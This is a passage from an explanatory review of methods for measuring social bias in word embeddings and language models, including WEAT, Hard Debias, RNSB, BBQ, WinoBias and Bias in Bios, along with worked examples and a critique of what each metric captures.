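The exponent c sets the strictness. At c = 1 a small lean counts a little, while at c = 0 any lean counts as 1. For 327 occupations in Google's word2vec vectors, Direct Bias at c = 1 was 0.08. That is somewhat above chance, since two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05.

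The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". An occupation's position between "she" and "he" correlated at 0.51 with American crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupation was.

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same direction to alter the embedding, a method known as Hard Debias. Its first step, neutralising, subtracts the gender component from every word that should be neutral and scales the result back to length 1:

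w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The second step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g and lie at equal distances on either side of the neutral words. "Babysit" is then equally close to both. A majority of crowd workers judged 19 per cent of 150 automatically generated "she–he" analogies to be stereotyped before the procedure, and 6 per cent afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by no more than 0.4 points.

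### What Hard Debias leaves behind

Neutralising makes Direct Bias zero by construction, so a score of zero afterwards is no evidence that the method has worked. It also has little effect on how neutral words relate to each other. If two words have gender components a and b, their cosine after neutralising is

(w · v − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If two occupations have a cosine of 0.50 and gender components of 0.08 each, the average in Google's vectors, removing those components lowers the cosine only to 0.497. With components of 0.30, it still falls only to 0.45. "Nurse" can therefore lose its link with "she" and remain close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

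Bolukbasi and colleagues called such links indirect bias. They attributed 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction, but gave only a few examples of how debiasing changed such associations. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the effect of debiasing systematically. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly towards each gender in the original vectors, excluding words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a clustering program to divide the debiased vectors for these 1,000 words into two groups, without giving it the original leanings. The groups matched those leanings with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing.

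In another experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 debiased words to predict whether each had originally leaned male or female. It classified 88.9 per cent of 4,000 other words correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With GN-GloVe, a method that tries to confine gender to one removable coordinate during training, the classifier reached 96.5 per cent.

WEAT still detected the bias when it used names. After Hard Debias, male and female names differed significantly in their associations with career versus family, mathematics versus arts, and, only just (p = 0.047), science versus arts. Gonen and Goldberg chose names for the last two tests because the debiasing methods handle explicit words such as "girl" and "brother" well. An auditor who tested only those words would have concluded that the bias was gone.

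The accuracy figures show that a later classifier can recover gender from the vectors, because the gender direction is only one sign of a word's associations and removing it leaves the others in place. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé classifier trained on biased past decisions, which could learn to favour men from stereotypical cues without using any explicitly gendered word. The figures do not mean that about 90 per cent of the bias remains. The experiments used only the most extreme words, and sports terms would stay close together because of their subject even if gender had played no part in the corpus.

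### Sentence encoders and language models

WEAT needs one fixed vector per word, which contextual models do not provide. Researchers therefore put the words into sentence templates, as *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) explains. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), introduced by May and colleagues in 2019, uses bland sentences such as "This is Emily" and "This is a nurse" and applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors.

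The SEAT templates are meant to be neutral, so that any difference comes from the inserted word. But a sentence vector also reflects grammar, length and the other words, which may obscure the effect of a name. A low SEAT score could mean either that the model lacks the association or that the template failed to reveal it. Distinguishing these requires trying other templates. Real users also rarely write sentences like these.

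Log-probability tests avoid vectors and use the predictions the model was trained to make. In the version by Kurita and colleagues (2019), a model such as BERT fills a blank in a sentence like "___ is a nurse". Comparing "he" and "she" directly would be misleading, because the model may prefer "he" in almost any sentence. The researcher therefore also hides the occupation and measures how probable each pronoun is without it. The score is

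log [P(she | nurse) / P(she)] − log [P(he | nurse) / P(he)]

Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.30 when the occupation is "nurse", and 0.60 and 0.15 when the occupation is hidden. "Nurse" doubles the probability of "she" and cuts that of "he" by a third, so the score is log 2 − log 0.67, or 1.10. The positive score indicates an association with women, even though "he" is more likely in both cases.

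Paired-sentence benchmarks extend the idea to whole sentences. CrowS-Pairs (2020) contains pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other and only the words for the group differ. For each sentence, the benchmark hides each shared word in turn and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the correct words. Scoring only the shared words helps keep a rare name from lowering a sentence's total just because it is rare. The benchmark score is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence has the higher total, and the ideal score is 50.

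This percentage does not measure how strong the preferences are. A model that assigns every stereotyped sentence a probability 1 per cent higher than its partner's scores 100, while a model with extreme preferences can score 50 if half of them go against the stereotype.

### Measurements on commercial embedders

The embedding models that companies now sell for search and classification also show gender associations, but these differ between models. Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Text Embedding Models*, compared nine models, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere and Voyage AI. For each occupation, they subtracted its similarity to "man" from its similarity to "woman", and did the same with "boy" and "girl". "Nurse" and "homemaker" were commonly closer to the female words and leadership positions to the male words, although OpenAI's model placed "CEO" closer to the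 female words.

An auditor's choice of word pair could reverse the measured gender association. In Cohere's model, "lawyer", "accountant" and "cleaner" were closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

In Meta's Llama 2, every occupation leaned female, and "construction worker" was among the strongest. This is poor evidence of a stereotype, because the vectors for "woman" and "girl" may be closer to most words in that model. If so, only the differences between occupations are informative. Comparing the size of the scores between models is also risky. The scores covered a range of about 0.04 in Voyage AI's model and 0.7 in a model from the Technical University of Darmstadt, but some of that gap may reflect how widely each model spreads its vectors rather than how strongly it separates men from women.

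Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo, in *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, used a version of WEAT that scores one word at a time. It takes the word's average similarity to eight female words, subtracts its average similarity to eight male words, and divides by the standard deviation of all 16 similarities. They applied it to the most frequent English words in five embedders:

| Embedder | Female-leaning among the top 100 words | Female-leaning among the top 100,000 words |
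|---|---|---|
| BGE | 14% | 46% |
| OpenAI | 62% | 63% |
| Cohere | 21% | 33% |
| Google | 31% | 29% |
| Microsoft | 17% | 14% |

In some models, measured gender bias depends heavily on how common the sampled words are. BGE, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, shows heavily male associations on the 100 most common words and nearly balanced ones on 100,000. Only the sample of words changes between these two measurements of the same model, though Chuthamsatid and colleagues conclude that models become less biased with a broader selection of words.

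They also identified 622 words closely related to large technology companies. In OpenAI's embedder, 202 of these words had at least a medium-sized association with women and 50 with men. In Microsoft's, 18 had such an association with women and 344 with men. Switching from one embedder to the other would reverse the association, though the figures do not measure the effect on a ranking of job applicants.

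### The Financial Conduct Authority's study

Dwyer and colleagues compared several measures on the same embeddings in their January 2025 study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They used three sets of static vectors (GloVe, word2vec and those of the software library spaCy) and three models (BERT, the sentence embedder SBERT and GPT-2). The six characteristics were gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background. They specified ten stereotypes in advance and tested each with WEAT, before and after applying Hard Debias for all six characteristics in turn. These are some of the effect sizes for GloVe, with p-values in brackets:

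| Association tested | Before Hard Debias | After Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic background and wealth | 1.49 (0.00) | 0.76 (0.02) |
| Ethnicity and risk | 1.06 (0.01) | −0.01 (0.52) |
| Socioeconomic background and education | 0.87 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.32) |
| Gender and work or family | −0.55 (0.995) | −0.04 (0.57) |
| Gender and seniority | −0.81 (1.00) | 0.01 (0.47) |
| Disability and health | −1.75 (1.00) | −1.95 (1.00) |

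The link between socioeconomic background and wealth was significant in every embedding except GPT-2. Such a link is unsurprising because the target words included "rich" and "poor". Background was also linked to education in GloVe, word2vec and SBERT; ethnicity to risk in GloVe and word2vec; and age to responsibility in word2vec and SBERT. Dwyer and colleagues reported no significant evidence that any of the embeddings associated men with work and women with family, although their non-technical summary gives this association as an example of what WEAT shows.

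They suspected that the effect was smaller because they had used words such as "he" and "she", whereas Caliskan and colleagues had used names. That could be the reason, but the p-values suggest another. The published word pairs put women before men, and the attribute lists put work before family. In that order, the expected stereotype produces a negative score and a one-sided p-value close to 1, as the table shows for GloVe. Testing in the other direction would change a p-value of 0.995 to about 0.005, which is significant.

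The disability test supports this explanation. "Unwell", "unhealthy" and "unfit" are in both the disability and poor-health word lists. A word's cosine with itself is 1, so the two lists were almost certain to be close, yet the score was −1.75 with a p-value of 1.00. This score makes sense only if the expected association counts as negative. With the direction reversed, gender would be significantly associated with work and family in three of the six embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and spaCy), and with seniority in four (GloVe, word2vec, SBERT and BERT). WEAT probably detected these stereotypes, but they came out as non-significant because the test was one-sided.

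The gender scores fell almost to zero after Hard Debias, but Dwyer and colleagues measured them with the same kind of explicitly gendered words that defined the direction Hard Debias removed. Their other measures were less favourable. They repeated Gonen and Goldberg's classifier experiment with a simpler classifier, which recovered the original gender lean of debiased GloVe vectors with 92 per cent accuracy. Accuracy exceeded 77 per cent for every embedding and characteristic.

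The study also tested each embedding on 95 analogies of the form "man is to educated as woman is to what?". The number of biased answers rose after debiasing in all six embeddings, from 17 to 33 in GloVe and from 4 to 29 in SBERT. Wrong answers also became more common, which makes the increase hard to interpret. SpaCy's vectors gave "unemployed" for ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor, and GPT-2's gave "uncle" for every analogy about men and women. This looks more like damage to the embeddings than a stronger prejudice. The study removed six directions in succession, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed only one, so it does not show that Hard Debias for gender alone would do the same harm.

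The method also depends on finding a direction that represents the characteristic. Except in GPT-2, no direction explained more than 40 per cent of the variation between the word pairs. GPT-2's directions explained more of it but seem less meaningful, because for all six characteristics the most extreme words included "quartered" at one end and "excavator" or "excavators" at the other. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that such models are unsuited to single words out of context.

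### Reliability of the scores

Every test above requires someone to decide which words represent a group. Chuthamsatid and colleagues used lists written by ChatGPT for their tests on race. The list for white people includes "American", "British" and "German", the list for black people includes "Congolese", "Haitian" and "Kenyan", and the list for Asian people includes "Brown". In BGE, 95 per cent of 100,000 words were closer to the white list than to the black one. But an English corpus is likely to connect everyday words with "American" more than with "Congolese" whatever its writers think about race, so the result mixes race with nationality and with how often people write about each country.

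Lists written in advance also miss prejudices that their writers do not think of. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who never thinks to test Indian surnames for caste bias. It proposes an algorithm that generates the tests from the embedding and a list of names. Crowd workers confirmed that most of the associations the algorithm found matched human stereotypes. However, it cannot find bias against groups whose names are not on the list or who have no distinctive names.

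Rare words cause a related problem. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they occurred too seldom in the corpus. Counts of word pairs cannot replace tests on embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume, yet the vector for "nurse" was closer to "female".

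*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. The effect size can be large even when the difference between scores is tiny. With one word in each target list, for example, the standard deviation is exactly half the difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. Longer lists reduce this problem, but the effect size still doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If every score in the example with John and Lisa were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.53 and the p-value 0.05.

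Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) as an alternative. For a word w and a single pair such as x = "he" and y = "she", it is

RIPA = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

With several pairs, the main direction of their differences replaces x − y. RIPA does not divide by a standard deviation, so a small association stays small. In skip-gram, RIPA also approximates an association in the corpus. If dot products equal PMI − log k, the log k cancels, and w · x − w · y is the logarithm of how much more strongly w is associated with "he" than with "she" in the corpus, relative to chance. This is approximate because the equation holds between a word vector and a neighbour vector, while RIPA uses two word vectors. RIPA also keeps the length of w, which can depend on how often the word occurs. Dwyer and colleagues scaled their vectors to length 1 to remove that influence.

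Different measures can rank the same embeddings differently. In the FCA study, spaCy's vectors gave the largest number of biased analogies before debiasing (24 out of 95), but their average gender lean was the closest to zero. This is partly because leans towards men and women cancel out in that average. Bolukbasi and colleagues had avoided this by using absolute values. SBERT gave only four biased analogies, yet its WEAT score for socioeconomic background and wealth was 1.46, about the same as GloVe's. Because each measure captures something different, a good score on one is weak evidence that an embedding is unbiased.

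None of the scores has a unit that corresponds to harm. Chuthamsatid and colleagues call an effect size of 0.8 "large", following a convention from psychology, but the number does not measure how many applicants would lose an interview or how many customers would wait longer for a reply. The only way to find out whether association scores nevertheless predict bias in a finished system is to build the system and measure both.

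## Measuring embeddings through a decision

Researchers can attach a small, controlled task to an embedding instead of building a complete system. The task turns vectors into outputs such as "negative" or "toxic", outcomes that embedding training alone does not produce.

### Relative Negative Sentiment Bias

Speer's tutorial followed this approach informally, with names and a sentiment classifier. Sweeney and Najafian's *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019) turned a similar set-up into a metric, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB). They objected that WEAT compares only two groups at a time and that a distance between vectors has no direct relation to discrimination.

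To calculate RNSB, a researcher trains a logistic regression on the vectors of a sentiment lexicon, as Speer did, and applies it to t identity terms of one kind, such as nationalities. The researcher then divides each term's probability of being negative by the sum of all t probabilities. The results p₁ to pₜ add up to 1. If the classifier treated all the terms alike, each would be 1/t. RNSB is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from that uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

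RNSB = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / (1/t)) = Σ pᵢ log(t pᵢ)

It is zero when all the terms have the same probability and log t when one term has all of it.

Suppose the classifier gives three nationalities probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. These already add up to 1, so RNSB is

0.2 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.9 + 0.5 log 1.5 = −0.102 − 0.032 + 0.203 = 0.069 nats

Sweeney and Najafian compared three sets of pre-trained vectors:

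| Identity terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

If these figures are in nats, GloVe's score for national origin equals the score if 54 per cent of the nationalities shared all the negative probability equally and the rest had none. For ConceptNet, the equivalent share is 99 per cent. Sweeney and Najafian describe ConceptNet's bias as an order of magnitude lower than the other two's, but for religion it is only 3.5 times lower than word2vec's. The ranking also depends on the terms. In Speer's test on names, word2vec showed slightly more disparity than GloVe, while RNSB is more than three times as high for GloVe as for word2vec.

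Because of the normalisation, RNSB does not measure how negative the scores are. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 also produce 0.069, although this classifier rates all three nationalities as almost certainly positive. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 produce only 0.0008, which is nearly perfect, although the classifier would label every nationality negative. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that relative comparisons in general can exaggerate differences between low scores and understate differences between high ones. Publishing the original probabilities alongside RNSB would solve this problem.

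The metric also depends on the lexicon. Sweeney and Najafian write that they "trust these labels to be unbiased", and that any bias in the result must therefore come from the embedding. But a label that is reasonable for product reviews, such as negative for "poor", can mislead elsewhere. If a corpus often mentions poverty in a certain country, a classifier trained on that label may rate the nationality as negative, even if the writers were sympathetic. Comparisons between embeddings are safer than a single score because they use the same lexicon. Repeating the test with another lexicon would show how much the result depends on the choice of lexicon.

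### Substitution tests

RNSB scores identity terms on their own, but real systems process sentences. Substitution tests, such as the Equity Evaluation Corpus, change only a name or identity term in a text and compare the outputs. They need no labelled data, because the outputs should be the same regardless of the correct answer.

In the Google blog post *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*, Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018) applied such a test to film reviews. They trained linear sentiment classifiers, each with a different pre-trained embedding, on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews. They then added "reviewed by" and a name to the 100 shortest test reviews, and compared the average scores for African American and European American names, and for male and female names. The gaps between groups depended on the embedding. They also trained a classifier on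 the same reviews without an embedding, which confirmed that the names' sentiment did not come from the reviews. A name makes up a larger part of a short review, so the effect on a typical review is probably smaller.

Packer and colleagues' second test, which needs no classifier, imitates a messaging app that suggests the reply whose vector is closest to that of the incoming message. For "Will the plumber be there today?", the bias score is the message's similarity to "Yes, she will" minus its similarity to "Yes, he will". They scored 200 occupations this way. A difference is not always a fault, since a question about a waitress should be closer to the "she" reply.

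Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tested two finished classifiers by completing the sentence "I hate …" with the names of famous people:

| Name | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Sentiment (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Timberlake | 0.90 | −0.30 |
| Katy Perry | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Taylor Swift | 0.74 | −0.40 |
| Rihanna | 0.69 | −0.60 |

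If a website removed comments with a toxicity score above 0.75, it would delete the first two sentences and keep the other two. The sentence about Rihanna has the lowest toxicity score of the four but the most negative sentiment score, so a name's effect on one task is a poor predictor of its effect on another.

In a larger test, Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 online comments from each of four collections and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest scores across names averaged 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, which is scored on a scale twice as wide.

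They also measured how often the label changed. If A is the set of comments that the classifier labels toxic with the original pronoun, and B is the set it labels toxic with a name, the label distance is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Averaged over the names, the distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues take this to mean that roughly 10 to 40 per cent of the comments labelled toxic could change label. That slightly overestimates how many lose the label. If A and B each contain 100 comments and share 80, the distance is 40/120, or 0.33, but only 20 of the original 100 comments lose the label. The names were also an extreme choice, since controversial people are more likely to have strong associations.

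A substitution test assumes that the substitution should not change the answer. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should have very different sentiment scores, so someone has to check which sentences are suitable. A classifier can also pass the test by making the same mistake with every name, or fail it because of differences too small to affect any decision. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend adding at least one metric based on the final predictions, because all six counterfactual metrics they fitted into their framework use probabilities.

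### Entailment tests

In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) used this task to test for stereotypes. "The accountant ate a bagel" gives no information about the accountant's gender, so it neither entails nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel" or "The woman ate a bagel". They combined 164 occupations with common activities and three pairs of gendered words to produce more than two million sentence pairs whose correct answer is neutral.

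A model built on GloVe gave a probability of 0.50 that "The driver owns a cabinet" entails "The man owns a cabinet", and a probability of 0.65 that the same sentence contradicts "The woman owns a cabinet". Dev and colleagues summarised such results in several scores, including Net Neutral, the average probability of the neutral answer, and Fraction Neutral, the share of pairs for which neutral is the most probable answer. Both should be 1. For occupations and gender, Net Neutral was 0.387 with GloVe and 0.421 with BERT, and Fraction Neutral was 0.394 with GloVe and 0.397 with BERT.

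These scores combine bias with ordinary error. A model that wrongly inferred both "man" and "woman" from every occupation would score zero, even though it treated the genders alike. When Dev and colleagues removed the direction between "he" and "she" from GloVe and retrained the model, Fraction Neutral rose from 0.394 to 0.519, while removing random directions raised it only to 0.405. Gender associations therefore explain some of the wrong answers, but the model still got nearly half the pairs wrong. Comparing the answers for "man" and "woman" directly would better separate bias from ordinary error.

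Entailment is closer to a practical use than the log-probability tests for language models, but it is not necessarily a better measure of bias. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared the two methods on the same stereotypes. They wrote an entailment version, with 38,144 items, of WinoQueer, a benchmark based on a survey of LGBTQ+ people that scores stereotypes by token probability. In one item, the premises are "They are transgender" and "They are cis", and the hypothesis is "They are overly sensitive". Their main bias score is the percentage of items in which the stereotype is more probable given the minority identity than given the majority identity, so 50 is ideal.

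The researchers tested nine models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, each in its original form and in two debiased versions. They tried eight formulas for turning entailment probabilities into a percentage that could be compared with the token-probability score. Among the BERT and RoBERTa models, the strongest relationship between the two scores had an R² of 0.328, so one score accounted for at most a third of the variation in the other. The scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. Debiasing one large BERT model with news articles improved its token-probability score from 70.7 to 58.5 but worsened its entailment score from 63.2 to 79.5.

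The entailment formulas also gave different results from each other, and only five of the 28 pairs had an R² above 0.5. Entailment was better at revealing particular stereotypes that remained after debiasing, such as those about drug use, but was more sensitive to how a stereotype was worded. Felkner and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in all cases, and recommend using both alongside tests on downstream tasks.

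Part of the disagreement may come from the extra training that entailment requires. Felkner and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 400,000 labelled sentence pairs, so the entailment scores reflect that training as well as the pre-trained model. They fine-tuned each model only once, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between runs. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 1.61 billion parameters.

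### WinoBias

Other benchmarks test a complete system on the task it was built for. WinoBias, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, is for coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. It has 3,160 sentences, each with two people identified by occupation and a pronoun that refers to one of them. The sentences follow two patterns, which these invented examples illustrate:

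- "The carpenter called the nurse because she needed a bandage." Only knowledge of the world shows that "she" is the carpenter.
- "The carpenter called the nurse and then thanked her for the advice." Grammar shows that "her" is the nurse, because otherwise it would be "herself".

Zhao and colleagues used American labour statistics to classify 40 occupations as stereotypically male or female. Carpenters are 2 per cent female and nurses 90 per cent, so the first example goes against the stereotype and the second matches it. A system passes if it is equally accurate on both kinds of sentence within each pattern, so one that is equally bad at both also passes. Zhao and colleagues note that passing does not prove a system free of gender bias.

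The division at 50 per cent makes "salesperson" (48 per cent female) a male stereotype and "editor" (52 per cent) a female one. Such weak cases probably shrink the measured gap. On the other hand, the sentences offer few clues apart from the stereotype, and Zhao and colleagues found that systems often ignore gender in ordinary text with more clues. The benchmark covers only occupations and male and female pronouns. Rudinger and colleagues published a similar set, the Winogender schemas, in a separate paper, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). The Winogender sentences differ only in the pronoun's gender, which makes the set a substitution test.

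### Bias in Bios

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. Each began with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed this sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred each subject's gender from pronouns, which leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

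For each occupation, De-Arteaga and colleagues calculate the true positive rate (TPR) gap, the difference between the shares of women and men in that occupation whom a classifier correctly identifies. Such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. In the test data, 14.6 per cent of the surgeons were women. One classifier recognised 54.5 per cent of the female surgeons and 71 per cent of the male ones, so women made up 11.6 per cent of the surgeons it correctly identified.

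That classifier used only a record of which words each biography contained, with no embedding. A TPR gap on this benchmark therefore does not by itself show that an embedding is biased. Attributing a gap to an embedding requires comparing it with the gap from another embedding or from a classifier that uses none.

The TPR gap also excludes false positives, such as a male physician whom the classifier mistakes for a surgeon. It may partly reflect differences in specialisation within an occupation, which affect what men and women write about their work. To isolate the effect of explicit gender words, De-Arteaga and colleagues also removed first names, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and counted how many predictions changed. The swap leaves other signs of gender in place, such as a mention of a husband.

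### Comments that mention an identity

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, used two datasets to test whether toxicity classifiers flag harmless comments that mention certain groups. One contains 77,000 artificial sentences, half of them toxic, that use 50 identity terms. The other contains 1.8 million real comments that crowd workers rated for toxicity. The workers also recorded which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of these comments.

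The datasets work with any measure of error, but Borkan and colleagues wanted one that does not depend on a threshold. They used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. One version, BPSN AUC, compares harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that do not. Suppose two harmless comments about gay people score 0.3 and 0.6, and two toxic comments about other subjects score 0.5 and 0.9. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. A low value means many thresholds would produce false positives for the group. On the artificial sentences, an early version of the Perspective toxicity classifier had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for the term "homosexual", which is worse than random.

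A second version, BNSP AUC, reverses the comparison to detect toxic comments about the group that score too low, and a third uses only comments that mention the group. All three can miss a consistent difference in scores that does not change the order of toxic and harmless comments. In one simulation, the group's scores were clearly higher than other scores, yet all three AUCs were at least 0.99. Borkan and colleagues therefore added two metrics that compare the group's scores with other scores, one for toxic comments and one for harmless comments.

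The real comments revealed more bias than the artificial ones but were also noisier. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off across the field. Templates give researchers precise control but less variety, while natural text is more realistic but may contain biases that are hard to distinguish from the model's.

The ratings are another weakness, because if crowd workers judge harmless comments about a group to be toxic, a classifier with the same prejudice will appear accurate. The identity labels also describe the people mentioned, not the writers, so the data cannot be used to test whether a classifier penalises comments in African American English.

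### BBQ

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) to test for bias in question answering. They wrote 325 templates about documented stereotypes and expanded them into 58,492 examples. The examples cover nine categories, including age, disability and religion, and two combinations of categories.

In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher. The question is "Who is bad at math?", and the possible answers are the girl, the boy and "unknown". The correct answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't say. A longer version provides the answer by describing one child as bored by easy work and the other as afraid of failing. Each version also comes with the opposite question, "Who is good at math?", so that a model's general preference for answering "the girl" is not mistaken for stereotyping.

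Besides accuracy, Parrish and colleagues calculate a bias score. For questions with enough information, it is

s = 2 × (answers that match the stereotype / answers that name a person) − 1

A perfect model scores zero, because the correct answer matches the stereotype in half the examples. For ambiguous questions, the score is multiplied by 1 minus the accuracy, so that a model is penalised less if it rarely guesses. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, and 30 of its other 40 answers match the stereotype. The matching fraction is 0.75, so the unadjusted score is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, and the adjusted score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

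A model that guesses at random also has a bias score of about zero, so the score is meaningful only alongside a measure of performance. Parrish and colleagues use accuracy, while *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) uses the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate. It is also important to report ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately, because a model that always answers "unknown" gets every ambiguous question right and every other question wrong. A capable model can also score zero if it favours a stereotype in some templates and its opposite in others. Most categories have only 25 templates, and Parrish and colleagues warn that a low score does not prove a model unbiased.

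BBQ records only the answer a model chooses. If a model gives the stereotyped answer a higher probability than the opposite one but still chooses "unknown", the benchmark counts no bias. Parrish and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted to measure bias that changes the output. BBQ's stereotypes are specific to English speakers in the United States. Zhang and colleagues say most other fairness datasets are also only in English.

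Researchers still use BBQ to test recent language models, but it has no category for occupations. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) therefore used it only for gender, nationality and religion. The missing category makes a model's BBQ score hard to compare with results from WinoBias or Bias in Bios, which both depend on associations between gender and occupation.

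## From fixed word vectors to a trained task model

The simplest way to build on a pre-trained embedding is to freeze it and train only a classifier on its vectors, as Speer did with GloVe. Any association in the vectors then reaches the classifier unchanged, and its effect on decisions depends on the weights the classifier learns.

Some static vectors now come from larger models. *StaRSE* (2026), a paper on a Russian sentence embedder, describes one tool for this, Model2Vec, which distils a fixed table of word vectors from an existing sentence embedder.

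### A two-feature example

Suppose a frozen embedding turns each job application into just two numbers. The first is 1 if the text describes relevant experience and −1 if it does not. The second is the text's gender association, 1 for male and −1 for female. A company trains a linear model to reproduce its recruiters' past scores:

score = 6 + u × experience + v × gender

The weights u and v depend on how the recruiters behaved. The table shows three possibilities:

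| Applicant | Vector | Recruiters ignored gender | Recruiters favoured men | Recruiters favoured women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced man | (1, 1) | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Experienced woman | (1, −1) | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Inexperienced man | (−1, 1) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Inexperienced woman | (−1, −1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Learned weights (u, v) | | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

If the recruiters ignored gender, the model's scores don't depend on it, however clearly the vectors encode it. If the recruiters favoured men, the model gives every man 2 points more than a woman with the same experience. If they favoured women, the gap is reversed. An intrinsic measure would give the same result in all three cases because the vectors are identical.

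Weakening an association doesn't necessarily help either. If a debiasing method halves the gender numbers to 0.5 and −0.5, training doubles v, and the 2-point gap returns. A penalty on large weights, which many developers use, would limit how much of the gap returns. In this example, the gap is guaranteed to close only if the gender number is set to the same value for everyone.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a general version for linear models. Let s be the average change in the vector when someone rewrites an application to present a man instead of a woman, and let α be the learned weights. The average change in the score is then s · α. In the example above, s is (0, 2), so the change is 2v.

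Isley and colleagues used a frozen OpenAI embedder and a linear model to predict admissions officers' scores, which range from 4 to 20, for 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. When they trained the model on the real scores, it rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version on average (± 0.56). They suggest that the vectors left out something relevant to admission that was correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. A model with more information about the applicants showed almost no bias.

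They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by the same amount before training. Each point of adjustment moved the bias about 1.8 points in men's favour. By their formula, an adjustment of about 0.35 points would cancel the original bias against men, and one of 2.5 points would turn it into a bias of 3.9 points against women. At 2.5 points, practically no women were among the top fifth of applicants.

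Task data can have a similar effect even if nobody alters the labels. *Null It Out* (2020) reports on classifiers that used the same pre-trained tweet encoder to label tweets as happy or sad. When half the tweets in each class were in African American English, the true positive rate (TPR) gap between dialects was 0.19. The gap was 0.45 when African American English made up 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones. Accuracy also rose, from 76 to 84 per cent, so ordinary training rewarded the classifier for using dialect.

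### Correlations between WEAT and task bias

Much research on debiasing embeddings assumes that a lower intrinsic bias score will make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research confirming this, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word vectors, measured the vectors' bias with WEAT, and froze them. Next, they trained a task model on the frozen vectors and measured the model's bias. They then altered the vectors and repeated the process to see whether the two bias measures changed together.

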